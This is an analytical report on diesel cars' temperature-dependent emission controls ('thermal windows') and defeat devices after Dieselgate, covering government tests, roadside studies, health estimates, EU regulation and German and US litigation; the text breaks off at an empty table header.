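The government reports give good support to a weaker version of Auto Krainer's claim that every maker of Euro 5 diesels used a window like the Caddy's. The British investigators found temperature-dependent EGR in both older Euro 5 engines and the newest Euro 6 ones. The French panel went further and called the use of defeat devices, as the regulation defines them, systematic. It found devices that responded to engine load, engine speed and vehicle speed as well as temperature.

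But the reports do not show that every company used a window like Volkswagen's. The French panel noted that companies reduced their controls under very different conditions. Peugeot-Citroën claimed to use EGR far below freezing and said that temperature had no threshold effect on its engines. The company said that after its first experience of fouling under the Euro 4 standard, from 2005, it changed how it controlled the valves and moved them elsewhere under the bonnet, which allowed it to widen the range for Euro 5. Renault also had fouled engines in the 2000s but responded by restricting EGR according to temperature.

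The French track results provide a partial check. The table below covers the seven Euro 5 passenger cars from outside the Volkswagen group that the panel tested entirely at or below 7.5 °C. None had a NOx trap or SCR system. The table excludes Volkswagen group cars because their software could have recognised the test cycle on the track.

| Car | Air temperature on the track | NOx (mg/km) | Multiple of the limit |
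|---|---|---|---|
| Citroën C5 1.6 | 0–5 °C | 334 | 1.9 |
| Citroën C4 Picasso 1.6 | 1.5–7.5 °C | 369 | 2.1 |
| Citroën C3 1.4 | 6 °C | 438 | 2.4 |
| Kia Sportage 1.7 | 3–6.5 °C | 686 | 3.8 |
| Citroën C5 2.0 | 4.5–5.5 °C | 868 | 4.8 |
| Renault Scénic 1.5 | 1.5–7 °C | 1,045 | 5.8 |
| Renault Laguna 2.0 | 3–6 °C | 1,367 | 7.6 |

All seven exceeded the limit, which fits Auto Krainer's point that Euro 5 technology struggled in the cold. But the worst car emitted four times as much as the best in similar air. The ranking is weak evidence because it compares single cars with different engines and mileages. Still, a fourfold difference makes it hard to argue that the state of the art forced every manufacturer to accept the same emissions.

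The results also cast some doubt on Peugeot-Citroën's account. A second Citroën C5 2.0 emitted only 318 mg/km at 11 to 12 °C, little more than a third of the figure for the car in the table. Two cars cannot establish how the software works, but the results are consistent with EGR that falls a good deal in the cold without reaching zero. A company could still say that EGR remains available at −10 °C, because that does not specify how much remains.

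The German reports do not support Auto Krainer's other claim, that the KBA had accepted thermal windows. The commission considered the high readings of 22 cars insufficiently explained, and the government sought changes to many of those cars. But it did not declare their thermal windows illegal. Auto Krainer could fairly say that the KBA had tolerated the practice and later approved Volkswagen's updated window, but this does not show that the KBA had examined each company's window and found it necessary.

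Competition probably helped the practice spread. A manufacturer that kept EGR running in the cold bore extra costs, while a rival that switched it off still passed the same test. The French panel listed material quality, cost and ease of maintenance among the reasons for the differences between companies. All the industry representatives it heard asked for stricter rules that left less room for interpretation and treated competitors more equally. They had an interest in blaming the law, but a common rule would have removed the advantage of using the exception broadly.

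Many companies used thermal windows, but this is weak evidence that engines needed them. Companies with similar valves, the same test and the same customers could easily arrive at similar limits. They would have benefited from those limits under the test whether or not the engines needed them.

### Why the authorities asked for voluntary updates

The British department interpreted its task narrowly. Its first objective was to find out whether other companies used Volkswagen's kind of software, and it said it had met this objective. The tests could not prove that Volkswagen was the only manufacturer using a defeat device, although AM Online, which covers the motor trade, reported that they had. The department's own explanation of the law described a defeat device as one that stays inactive in the official test and becomes active on the road. A thermal window that begins just below laboratory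 temperatures fits this description.

The department accepted, however, that a defeat device could be legal. It had seen manufacturers' evidence that without temperature-dependent control, EGR parts and some fundamental elements of the engine would suffer material damage, and it added that owners might face large repair bills. This supports reducing emissions control somewhat in some conditions, but the department also said that its tests could not show how well any particular manufacturer balanced durability against emissions. It therefore accepted the need for thermal windows in general without deciding whether any company had set its limits correctly.

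The department also noted that Regulation 715/2007, unlike the American rules, does not explain how the exceptions apply or how an approval authority should evaluate them. It asked the European Commission for clearer legislation and urged companies to improve existing cars voluntarily.

The French panel was more sceptical of the engineering but reached much the same conclusion. It stated that carmakers were systematically using defeat devices, that the regulation permitted them under certain conditions, and that nobody had yet proved these conditions were met. The companies still had to show that the reliability problems were serious and likely enough to justify the devices at the temperatures they had announced. The panel suggested that the French consumer-protection authority could investigate. Most companies had come to their hearings without all the requested information and promised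 to send the rest, but few did.

The panel concluded that it had not demonstrated the use of illegal devices and could not rule it out. It could instead have treated that silence as a failure to justify the devices. In 2016 the authorities largely acted as though they had to prove that the engine did not need protection, which required evidence held mostly by the manufacturer. If the carmaker must prove that the exception applies, as Cockerill later held in England, an insufficient explanation leaves the ban in force. Under that rule, the German commission's 22 insufficiently explained cars would have been strong candidates for enforcement.

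In two cases where nobody had to judge a claim of engine protection, the response was a recall. Volkswagen had admitted illegal devices, and the KBA required a recall. Renault's Captur and Kadjar with one 1.5-litre Euro 6 engine exceeded the legal limit in the official test because of an error in the software that cleaned sulphur from the NOx trap, so Renault prepared a recall of more than 15,000 vehicles and submitted it to the French approval authority. For thermal windows, where somebody did have to judge such a claim, Renault and Opel offered updates to owners, and Fiat Chrysler expressly said that its free update was not a recall campaign.

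Voluntary measures could reach drivers sooner than a contested order, and the German programme covered about 630,000 cars across Europe. But companies could choose what to offer. Fiat Chrysler's update covered Euro 6 diesels, but both cars discussed at its French hearing, the Doblo and the Jeep Cherokee, were Euro 5 models. Ford ruled out any update to cars already on the road.

The authorities' powers also depended on which country had approved a car. The UK had approved the emissions of only 17 of the 37 models in its programme, and France had approved 37 of its 86 test vehicles. For the rest, these governments could publish results and put pressure on the manufacturer, but only another country could withdraw the certificate. The Fiats in the French sample had Italian emissions approval and the Jeep had Dutch approval. According to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French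 parliament, the German transport ministry relied on a KBA investigation when it publicly accused Fiat Chrysler in September 2016 of using software that disabled emission controls on some diesel engines. The accusation did not in itself change approvals issued by other countries.

The European Parliament's political inquiry considered these failures together. It described strategies that, according to Parliament's summary, could suggest the use of prohibited defeat devices, and it criticised the Commission for lacking the political will to act on high NOx emissions. According to European Sources Online, an information service on the EU, the inquiry concluded that the Volkswagen scandal was part of a much wider problem across the industry. Parliament adopted the report in plenary in April 2017. The committee had no power to withdraw an approval, and its findings did not settle whether any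 particular thermal window was legal.

In 2016, after its commission had reported, the German transport ministry said in a letter that it had ordered the KBA to require a declaration from every manufacturer before granting type approval. A company using engine-protection devices would have to disclose how they worked in the software and why it considered them necessary. The KBA would check the answer, using road measurements in cases of doubt. The French panel wanted companies to make these justifications public. It also asked its government to seek a study of abolishing the exceptions immediately, arguing that air quality and the climate mattered as much as the safety of the engine.

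## How much more cars polluted outside the window

The government programmes of 2016 mostly tested one car per model on a few days, so they could not show how emissions changed with temperature across millions of cars, or how much of the change came from software. Independent researchers have since studied both questions by measuring emissions at the roadside, reading the engine software and re-analysing the governments' results. Others have used this work to estimate how many people the extra NOx has killed.

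### Roadside measurements in the cold

Grange, Farren and colleagues (2019), in *Strong Temperature Dependence for Light-Duty Diesel Vehicle NOx Emissions*, measured the exhaust of passing traffic at 26 sites in England, Scotland and Wales in 2017 and 2018. They shone infrared and ultraviolet light across a single lane and used the amount each exhaust plume absorbed to calculate grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel burnt. A car has very little chance of recognising this kind of test. A camera recorded each number plate, which gave them the model and emission standard, and nearby weather stations supplied the air temperature. They collected about 300,000 measurements from some 201,000 cars and small vans, at temperatures from 0.5 to 24.8 °C.

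Diesel vehicles emitted 6.3 g of NOx per kilogram of fuel in the warmest air and 17 g in the coldest. Emissions from petrol vehicles on the same roads changed very little with temperature. The table shows diesel cars' emissions relative to their level at 20 °C, the lowest temperature the official test allows. The ranges are standard errors.

| Air temperature | Before Euro 6 | Euro 6 with NOx trap | Euro 6 with SCR |
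|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1.67 ± 0.37 | 1.82 ± 0.63 | 2.03 ± 0.49 |
| 5 °C | 1.44 ± 0.12 | 1.78 ± 0.23 | 1.48 ± 0.16 |
| 10 °C | 1.28 ± 0.07 | 1.68 ± 0.12 | 1.14 ± 0.10 |
| 15 °C | 1.20 ± 0.09 | 1.42 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.13 |
| 20 °C | 1.00 ± 0.15 | 1.00 ± 0.26 | 1.00 ± 0.25 |
| 25 °C | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 0.51 ± 0.71 | 0.72 ± 0.71 |

Euro 6 cars emitted much less NOx in total, so a similar percentage rise added less NOx to the air. Grange and colleagues then applied the British results to daytime temperatures across Europe and estimated that diesel vehicles had emitted 38 per cent more NOx on average than they would have at 20 °C. In winter the increase was 45 to 60 per cent in London and up to 75 per cent in Scandinavia and the Baltic states. The researchers assumed that other countries' diesels behave like the British sample. Their estimates are cautious in one respect, because they assumed no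 further rise below 0.5 °C, where they had no measurements.

A separate European roadside study from IVL, the Swedish environmental research institute, also found that air temperature strongly affected emissions. Its results agreed well with measurements from instruments on board cars, which gives some support to the roadside method.

But cold air explains only part of the excess. Emissions in the coldest air were 2.7 times those in the warmest, while the Euro 5 cars in the British government's road tests averaged more than six times the legal limit.

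The roadside results also don't prove that software caused the rise in emissions in cold weather. Grange and colleagues saw "potential evidence" of thermal windows because Euro 6 cars with traps and those with SCR emitted similar amounts at 25 °C, inside the range of the official test, but their emissions diverged as the air got colder. However, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to data from thousands of cars with different settings, so a sharp threshold in any one model would not have shown up.

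Several other things could make a diesel dirtier in winter. Cold air holds less water vapour, and water vapour in the cylinder cools combustion and reduces NOx. Grange and colleagues corrected for this with a standard method and found that humidity explained only a small part of the rise, though they doubted whether the method suits modern cars. They could not tell whether a passing car's engine was warm or whether its SCR system had reached working temperature. They also modelled emissions on air temperature alone, although they had the data to calculate engine load. If the cold-day measurements happened to come from sites where cars were accelerating or climbing, some of the effect of engine load would appear in the model as an effect of cold. The petrol results make this less likely but do not rule it out, because petrol cars control NOx differently.

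The differences between manufacturers are better evidence that design mattered. Among diesels older than Euro 6, General Motors vehicles emitted 9 g/kg more at 0–10 °C than at 20–30 °C, and Mazda vehicles emitted 8.6 g/kg more. The difference was 2.4 g/kg for BMW and 2.6 g/kg for Mitsubishi. Weather affects every company's engines, so it seems unlikely to explain a gap that wide on its own.

General Motors had also described its settings. Its Opel and Chevrolet brands told the Dutch approval authority that they switched EGR off at 14 or 18 °C, depending on the engine, according to *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* (Meyer, Bernard and colleagues, 2023). The companies blamed the quality of the parts they had used and the influence of temperature on the emission control system. The case against these engines is reasonably strong because the companies admitted the threshold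 and the engines showed the largest rise in the roadside data. When a company has admitted nothing, the roadside data cannot show whether software or hardware caused the rise.

### What reading the software adds

*How They Did It* (2017), by Contag, Li and colleagues, took a more direct approach by analysing firmware, the software stored in a device, in this case the engine control unit. Regulators measure what comes out of the tailpipe and always follow the same procedure, which the researchers believed had given manufacturers an opening to cheat. The team came from Ruhr University Bochum and the University of California, San Diego, and worked with the independent researcher Felix Domke.

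An international team developed a way to search firmware for defeat devices automatically, without running it in a car. They examined about 900 firmware images (copies of the software in a control unit) spanning eight years and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, according to CarNewsCafe's *International Team Reveals Mechanisms of VW, Fiat Software Emissions Defeat Codes*. The share of cars with such a device could differ from the share of images, since one model can have many software versions and one version can run in many cars.

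The team identified two families of devices, one at Volkswagen and a simpler one at Fiat Chrysler. In the Fiat 500X, the control unit restricted an emission control to the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. The official laboratory test is shorter, so the car would finish it before the time ran out. The time limit appears as a number in the code, but a tester measuring only the exhaust would have to drive for longer, notice the rise in emissions and then rule out other explanations, such as a burn-off of soot in the particulate filter.

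Dutch officials found something similar in external tests of a Suzuki with a Fiat Chrysler engine, which suggested that EGR depended on how long the engine had been running. Meyer and colleagues quote the officials' report, which says that Fiat Chrysler could not explain the finding but also said the car had a time-related switch.

An expert who read the software's calibration could also settle the dispute between buyer and seller over the Caddy's thermal window and find reductions that apply at temperatures or altitudes nobody has tested.

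An analyst who finds such code still has to check whether the carmaker enabled it. Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler both used a control unit made by Bosch, and carmakers switched on the relevant code by entering particular values, according to UC San Diego. Thermal windows are harder still to judge, because control units ordinarily adjust EGR to temperature. An analyst can find the carmaker's threshold in the software, but can't tell from the software whether a lower threshold would have harmed the engine, or how much extra NOx the car emitted because of the carmaker's choice.

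### Isolating the effect of one calibration

The lawyers and experts in the English litigation had nearly everything earlier investigators lacked. They examined the original and updated software of a set of sample cars, restored earlier versions, and tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road. The owners alleged roughly 40 different defeat devices. They said about seven detected the test, and the rest simply made the emission controls less effective outside the test.

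Even so, Cockerill was not fully satisfied with any of the methods the experts used to isolate the effect of a particular calibration on NOx. According to *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court's press summary of her judgment, the owners have to prove that a device made emission control less effective. She also found that desktop analysis, in which experts work from engineering data without measuring a car, will usually not be enough without test results, and that test results are themselves difficult to interpret.

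Calculation alone is unreliable partly because of how these cars control EGR. Only the Mercedes cars and some of the Fords in the sample had software that set the EGR rate directly. In most of the others, the software set a target for the mass of fresh air entering the engine, and the valve opened or closed to reach it. A higher air target means less EGR, but the parties disputed whether the relationship was always direct, and also how EGR affected NOx. An expert who finds a temperature correction in the software must therefore still work out its effect on EGR and then the effect on NOx, and both steps are uncertain.

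Testing has a different problem, because an update can change many settings at once and a comparison between the old and new software measures their combined effect. Experts could in principle change only the temperature threshold. But the engineers chose the other settings for an engine that used less EGR in the cold, so the altered car might run badly, and no manufacturer would have sold it. The fairer comparison is with a car designed from the start to keep EGR running, but no such car exists to test.

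Volkswagen's updates offer a rough substitute. *Post-Dieselgate* (Grange, Farren and colleagues, 2020) compared cars with the EA189 engine before and after the scandal, using 23,000 roadside measurements of Euro 5 diesels taken in the UK between 2012 and 2018. NOx emissions from the 2.0-litre cars, which received only new software, fell by 30 per cent after allowing for temperature. Those from the 1.6-litre cars, which also received a simple hardware part, fell by 36 per cent. Other makes showed no such change. Since the 2.0-litre engine itself had not changed, the old software had caused a substantial share of its NOx. The result does not measure the effect of a thermal window, though, because the old software also had test recognition and the Caddy's updated software still had a thermal window.

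A 30 per cent cut still leaves a car far above the limit if it started at several times the limit. Fiat Chrysler told officials that one update for Euro 5 vehicles would bring emissions down only to six times the limit, and that it could do no better without large hardware changes. The European Court of Auditors, which had limited data, found that recalls of more than 10 million vehicles of various brands had only a small effect on NOx. The updates may have been too modest, or carmakers may have built engines that could not run cleanly outside the test with any software.

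Some test patterns point to software more clearly. Meyer and colleagues describe cars whose emissions rise when conditions leave the range of the official test and stay high after conditions return to it, until a specific event resets the system. If the cars were simply reacting to cold air, their emissions should fall as the air warms. Even this pattern is not conclusive for a car with a NOx trap or SCR, because a catalyst that has filled up or cooled down also takes time to recover.

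### How many cars

Meyer and colleagues at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to know how many models probably contained a prohibited device under the narrow reading of the exception that the EU's highest court had adopted by 2022. They collected 13 reports from EU governments, the UK and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The reports covered 1,559 tests of 219 diesel models approved under Euro 5 or early Euro 6 rules.

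They set two thresholds for each type of test. They considered a prohibited device likely above the "suspicious" threshold and almost certain above the "extreme" one. The last column of the table gives the main thresholds for a Euro 6 car that emitted 50 mg/km in its approval test, when the limit was 80 mg/km.

| Type of test | Suspicious | Extreme | Example car (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test with very small changes | 1.1 × approval result | 1.3 × legal limit | 55 and 104 |
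| Laboratory or track test with moderate changes, such as colder air or higher speed | 1.5 × approval result | 3 × legal limit | 75 and 240 |
| Ordinary road driving, including roadside measurement | 2.1 × legal limit | 4 × legal limit | 168 and 320 |

For tests that began with a warm engine, they set the suspicious threshold at 0.6 times the approval result, because a warm car should emit less than one starting cold. The Joint Research Centre's threshold was 1.5 times that result, and 67 per cent of the Euro 5 models and 57 per cent of the Euro 6 models exceeded even this higher figure.

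In the government tests, 209 of the 219 models exceeded the suspicious threshold at least once, and 151 exceeded the extreme one. Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in nearly a million roadside measurements, which they grouped by engine family. They left out cars more than five years old to limit the effect of wear. Average emissions exceeded the suspicious threshold in 93 of the 94 engine families and the extreme threshold in 69.

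The counts of high-emitting models are less reliable than the roadside averages. A model needed only one high result to count, so models that governments tested more often had more chances to fail. Some reports also focused on cars that had already done badly. The thresholds for road driving are based partly on petrol cars, because most of those were thought to comply with the rules. This is a sensible standard for a clean car, but a diesel that exceeds it may have poor hardware rather than prohibited software.

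The ICCT's *“Suspicious” emission levels were found in at least 77% of tests* (2023) lists faults in individual cars or whole model families, faulty instruments and undetected cleaning cycles as innocent explanations, but calls them exceedingly rare. Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) include poor maintenance, tampering by owners and deficient official tests among the possible reasons for high diesel emissions on the road. Weak tests matter most here because they let a company sell a heavily polluting car without hiding anything.

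The evidence is firmer for a smaller group of models because their makers described the emission control strategies, so nobody has to infer them from measurements. From interviews in five government reports, Meyer and colleagues identified 66 models whose makers had described strategies that, in the researchers' view, the EU court's rulings would prohibit. Of these, 48 reduced emission control in cold air, 16 at high load and 10 when driving with a warm engine, with some models in more than one group. Whether these strategies are illegal depends on the legal test.

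The ICCT estimated in 2023 that 19 million cars with suspicious emissions were still in use in the EU and the UK, 13 million of them from models with extreme emissions. Its *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) gives lower estimates of 16 million and 11 million. All these figures assume that every car of a model emits as much as the ones researchers measured.

### How many deaths

The widest-ranging estimate of the harm comes from a study by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), commissioned by the environmental law organisation ClientEarth. CREA's announcement of the study, *124,000 premature deaths in EU and UK* (2025), puts deaths so far at 124,000. For 2009 to 2050, the study projects 205,000 premature deaths, 152,000 new cases of childhood asthma and €1.2 trillion in health costs from 4,000 kilotonnes of excess NOx. The law firm Mishcon de Reya gives the same numbers of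 deaths and asthma cases, but with 2040 as the final year. Its *Campaign groups seek to intervene in dieselgate litigation* puts the UK's share at 16,000 deaths between 2009 and 2024.

CREA's calculation for diesel vehicles suspected of having prohibited devices started from roadside measurements, according to ClientEarth's release of the same title (2025). CREA's *Health impacts of diesel vehicles suspected of using prohibited defeat devices* refers to the ICCT's suspicious threshold as the sign of a likely device. The estimate therefore shares that threshold's weaknesses and does not independently confirm the ICCT's findings. ClientEarth had also given the ICCT legal advice that helped shape the scope of its 2023 study.

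The estimate is still plausible in size. If the 124,000 deaths cover 2009 to 2024, they average about 7,750 a year. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute's *5,000 deaths anually from dieselgate in Europe* describes a separate estimate that Europe could have avoided about 5,000 deaths a year if diesel cars and vans had met the limits on the road. Both figures are well below the 35,400 European deaths in 2015 that Meyer and colleagues cite for all diesel road vehicles, including lorries.

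Neither estimate separates out the deaths caused by thermal windows. CREA's covers excess NOx from any cause in the suspected cars, including temperature thresholds, timers, high load and Volkswagen's test recognition. The roadside data allow a very rough upper bound on thermal windows' share of diesel NOx. If cold air added 38 per cent to diesel NOx, it caused a little over a quarter of the total (0.38 ÷ 1.38), and thermal windows caused some part of that.

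CREA's press release also calls the emissions "illegally high", which assumes that the limits applied on the road. In the English case, the owners and the carmakers agreed that these cars did not have to meet the approval limits outside the laboratory test. Emissions above the limit could therefore damage people's health without being unlawful, and the owners had to show that a prohibited device caused them.

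## Rule changes and court tolerance, 2016 to 2021

From 2016 the EU gave approval authorities more information about how new diesels control their emissions, and it began to limit NOx emissions on the road. The engine-protection exception kept its 2007 wording. The new rules applied mainly to new models, so national authorities and courts still had to decide what the exception allowed for the millions of cars already sold.

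### The duty to declare emission strategies

The Commission could have acted much earlier. Regulation 715/2007 had given it the power to set detailed rules for applying the ban on defeat devices (ICCT, 2016). It used the power after the Volkswagen scandal, in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* of 20 April 2016.

This regulation distinguishes a base emission strategy, which runs across the car's whole range of speeds and engine loads, from an auxiliary one. An auxiliary emission strategy replaces or modifies the base strategy for a specific purpose, in response to particular ambient or operating conditions, and "only remains operational as long as those conditions exist". A thermal window that cuts EGR in cold air fits this definition. Like the American term AECD, the label is neutral. The definition excludes software that keeps emissions high after the air has warmed up again, which researchers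 have since reported in some cars.

Carmakers now had to give the approval authority an "extended documentation package". The package had to describe every base and auxiliary strategy, the settings each auxiliary strategy changes, the conditions in which it operates, and which strategies are likely to be active during the official tests. Nissan would have had to write down its 17 °C threshold before approval.

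The articles of the regulation did not require a carmaker to prove that it needed each strategy. DefTerre's policy briefing *Strengthening Defeat Device Regulation* (2016) argued that a working system needs disclosure, a process for evaluating what companies disclose, and penalties for breaching the disclosure duty or the ban. The 2016 regulation dealt mostly with disclosure. It made the documentation package "strictly confidential", so buyers and independent researchers could not check the carmaker's reasons. The authority could leave the package with the manufacturer if officials had reviewed and dated it and could inspect it later.

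A December 2016 draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Regulation* (2016), also required the package to include a declaration that the car contained no defeat device outside the exceptions. The declaration had the same weakness as the assurances carmakers gave British officials before the 2016 tests. The final act, the Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017), followed in June 2017 and increased the authorities' supervision of emission strategies.

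Authorities applied these duties differently. The European Commission's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1832* (2018) introduced a common format for the package and a common method for assessing auxiliary strategies because, according to its recitals, experience had shown a need to harmonise their practice. It also dropped the confidentiality clause. According to the Commission's *Legal analysis on obligation to disclose information in extended documentation package*, the regulation instead required the authority itself to keep the package for at least ten years after approval.

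### Testing on the road

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* created the real driving emissions (RDE) test, which uses portable equipment to measure a car's emissions on public roads. At first the results were used only for monitoring. Binding NOx limits applied to new car models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019.

A road test needs limits on the weather, because a clean car may still fail in extreme weather. The regulation defines moderate conditions, from 0 to 30 °C and up to 700 metres of altitude, and extended conditions, from −7 to 35 °C and up to 1,300 metres. For a transitional period the minimum temperatures were milder, at 3 °C for moderate conditions and −2 °C for extended ones. A trip outside the extended range does not count as a valid test.

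The Euro 6 limit is 80 mg/km, but the Commission multiplied it by a "conformity factor". Carmakers could first request a factor of 2.1 for a transitional period. The second factor, 1.5, allowed for the measurement error of portable equipment. Officials also divided emissions produced in extended conditions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit. The table shows the emissions these rules allowed, assuming that a whole trip took place in one set of conditions.

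| Conditions | NOx allowed with factor 2.1 | NOx allowed with factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 168 mg/km | 120 mg/km |
| Extended | about 269 mg/km | 192 mg/km |
| Beyond extended | No on-road limit | No on-road limit |

These allowances were generous, and the European Parliament wanted a lower factor. But the average Euro 6 car in the British government's road tests had emitted 500 mg/km, so even the weakest limit required a large improvement. A car also had to meet the limit separately in the urban part of the trip, so carmakers could not offset high emissions in town with low emissions on the motorway.

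A car with the updated Caddy's thermal window could still pass if it had an SCR system strong enough to remove the extra NOx, since the test measures only the exhaust. A Euro 5 car that relied on EGR alone would have difficulty passing, but the test did not apply to Euro 5 cars.

The new RDE test also covers a limited range of conditions. The European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might optimise cars for the test and leave NOx high outside this range, and suggested testing beyond it. The range does not legally determine which emission controls a car may switch off. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2019) explained that the base strategy should stay active outside the range too, unless the approval authority has accepted an auxiliary strategy. At −10 °C, which is outside the range, whether a car may reduce its emission controls therefore again depends on how an official judges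 the carmaker's claim that the engine needs protection.

### The Commission's guidance of January 2017

On 26 January 2017 the Commission published guidance on how to make that judgment. The 11-page document was not binding, according to GreenFleet's *European Commission issues guidance on policing manufacturers' emissions*. It built on a test protocol that the Commission and its Joint Research Centre had developed with national authorities.

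The first step was to vary the official test and look for suspicious behaviour. The trade magazine WardsAuto lists the signs authorities were supposed to look for: higher emissions after a hot start than a cold one, thermal windows, and controls that respond to a timer or to the car's speed.

A bad result did not prove that the car broke the law, so the second step was to obtain an explanation. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the European commissioner for industry, said that strategies which raise emissions outside the test were illegal "unless technically justified in exceptional cases", and that the burden of proof lay with the carmaker. In 2016 the authorities had mostly not put that burden on carmakers.

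The third step was to test the explanation. WardsAuto describes three things that a carmaker would have to prove:

- The strategy increases emissions on the road only slightly.
- No better technology or design on the market would allow better emission control or safer operation.
- Without the strategy, the engine would suffer "sudden and irreparable" damage.

WardsAuto attributes these conditions to the 2016 regulation, but that regulation's articles do not contain them. They probably come from the guidance or from the stricter approval rules that the Commission was preparing at the time.

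Most of the explanations companies gave in 2016 would fail at least one condition. A carmaker that blamed soot would have to show why cleaning or replacing the valve could not prevent the damage. Peugeot-Citroën's claim that it used EGR well below freezing would count against a rival that reduced it at 17 °C. The condition about better technology also covers hardware, so a company could no longer rely on a risk that a cooler bypass would have removed. Some thermal windows could still pass, such as one that reduced EGR only in extreme cold to stop ice from entering the engine.

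The effect of the guidance depended on the national authorities. Its stated purpose was to help them take a position on the strategies that carmakers had revealed during the national investigations, which concerned cars already on the road. The campaign group Transport & Environment welcomed it in *EU ‘defeat device’ guidelines leave governments with no excuses*, but objected that it would not compel anyone to clean up 29 million dirty diesels. Kathleen Van Brempt, who chaired the European Parliament's inquiry, was also unsure how far authorities would apply it to existing cars. The Joint Research Centre tried the method on 15 vehicles (Clairotte et al., 2018, *Joint Research Centre 2017 light-duty vehicles emissions testing*).

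Germany's government was not persuaded, and later argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union in the Caddy case that damage did not have to be sudden for the exception to apply. It also argued that the word "need" should be read to allow for manufacturers' economic interests.

### Volkswagen's recall update

The KBA had ordered Volkswagen to remove the test recognition from its EA189 diesels. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Volkswagen's update removed it but controlled EGR with the thermal window that the buyer of the Caddy complained about. The KBA approved the update and left the cars' type approvals in place.

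The official remedy for an illegal defeat device therefore contained another device whose legality depended on the engine-protection exception. British roadside measurements showed that the update was still an improvement. But *Diesel Euro 5 and early Euro 6 cars on road emissions performance* (2023), an open letter from the ICCT, cited measurements taken in Milan, Krakow and Prague in 2021 and 2022. In those measurements, vehicle families from Volkswagen and other companies that had recalled or updated cars still greatly exceeded the limits.

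The KBA had practical reasons to accept the window, since the engines were already built and a recall that caused valves to jam would have harmed owners who had done nothing wrong. It may also have believed that the law allowed the window. After the approval, Volkswagen could argue that the responsible authority had examined the company's reading of the exception and agreed with it. The Commission had published its guidance more than three months before the Caddy received the update in May 2017, although the KBA may have approved the design earlier.

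### The German ruling of January 2021

Thousands of German buyers sued carmakers over thermal windows. The leading decision was *Beschluss vom 19. Januar 2021* (2021), from Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof). The buyer had paid €32,106.20 in January 2012 for a new Mercedes C 220 CDI, a Euro 5 car without SCR that the KBA had never recalled. He alleged that the software reduced EGR when the outside temperature was in single digits above zero and eventually switched it off. He wanted to return the car for €22,208.71, the price less an allowance for use.

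His contractual claims had expired, and the appeal court in Cologne held that the type-approval rules were not meant to protect individual buyers, so breaking them gave him no right to damages. That left section 826 of the German Civil Code, under which a person who intentionally harms another in a way that offends good morals must pay compensation. Breaking a law and causing a financial loss is usually not enough to meet this test. The conduct must also be especially reprehensible.

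In May 2020 the same court had found that Volkswagen's test recognition met it. Volkswagen had decided to ignore the limits on the road and developed software to deceive the KBA. The judges treated this as equivalent to deceiving the buyers directly.

The judges saw Daimler's thermal window differently because it did not distinguish between a test and ordinary driving. At the same temperature, speed and load, the EGR rate was the same in both. They assumed for the sake of argument that the window was illegal and that Daimler had used it to cut costs and increase profits, but this was not enough. The buyer also had to show that the people acting for Daimler knew they were using a prohibited device and accepted that they were breaking the law.

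The judges' distinction describes the software accurately, but it helps any carmaker whose thermal window covers little more than the laboratory's temperatures. The judges considered Daimler's reasons for choosing its limits only as possible evidence of what its staff knew.

The Federal Court nevertheless set aside the Cologne judgment and sent the case back, because the Cologne court had ignored one of the buyer's arguments. He had argued that Daimler told the KBA only that EGR was "kennfeldgesteuert" (controlled by stored tables of values), without mentioning temperature. The Federal Court reasoned that if Daimler had concealed the role of temperature during type approval, that could suggest its staff knew the window was illegal. Daimler still welcomed the ruling in *So-called thermal windows* (2021), saying it confirmed the company's legal opinion on some important points.

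### How an arguable reading protected carmakers

Because buyers had to prove knowledge, the vagueness of the exception helped carmakers in court. The Cologne judges had reasoned that the law on thermal windows was unclear, and that where a company could seriously argue that it was protecting the engine or its parts, a court could not simply assume that its staff knew they were breaking the law. A Bavarian court used almost the same words when it dismissed a claim in *BeckRS 2021, 67721* (2021). A carmaker could therefore defeat a claim without proving that its engine needed the window, because the buyer could not prove that anyone in the company had known the argument was wrong.

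Evidence of that kind was hard to find. The relevant time was the date of purchase, so the Mercedes buyer could not rely on Daimler's later decision to offer voluntary updates. The descriptions companies had given to approval authorities were not public. The buyer's argument about the KBA form depended on a document Daimler had produced in a parallel case, which involved a car he said was comparable.

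The authorities' conduct also helped the defence. The KBA had approved Volkswagen's window, and the German government was defending such windows in Luxembourg. It would have been hard to persuade a judge that an engineer in 2012 must have known such a window was illegal when the regulator still thought years later that it could be legal. But the regulator's view may have rested partly on what the companies had told it, which would make it weak evidence that their reading of the law was reasonable.

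There is a fair argument for the German result, since section 826 deals with serious wrongdoing and a company should not face that accusation because a court later reads an unclear law more strictly. But buyers had hardly any other claim, and the KBA was unwilling to act, so an illegal window could cost a carmaker nothing. German courts first allowed claims based on negligence in 2023.

By then the same rule had decided many cases. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil vom 13. Januar 2022* (2022) confirmed that the rule applied to windows fitted at the factory as well as to those added by an update. The court kept the rule after the EU's highest court interpreted the exception narrowly in December 2020, because a stricter reading of the law in 2020 does not show what a company's staff believed in 2012.

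### Why the American cases were different

American regulators could avoid much of this argument by accusing companies of leaving AECDs out of their applications. On 12 January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight software functions in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups. Several reduced or shut off EGR in certain conditions, such as at motorway speeds. The EPA had not yet decided whether the functions were defeat devices. Fiat Chrysler replied that its strategies were properly justified, much as it had told the French panel, but this reply did not address the charge of non-disclosure.

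The company settled in 2019. Daimler settled in September 2020, four months before the German ruling that went mostly in its favour. Cummins, which made the diesel engines for larger Ram pickups, announced an agreement in December 2023, and the American authorities published its terms in January 2024.

| Company | Vehicles | Allegations | Civil penalty | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
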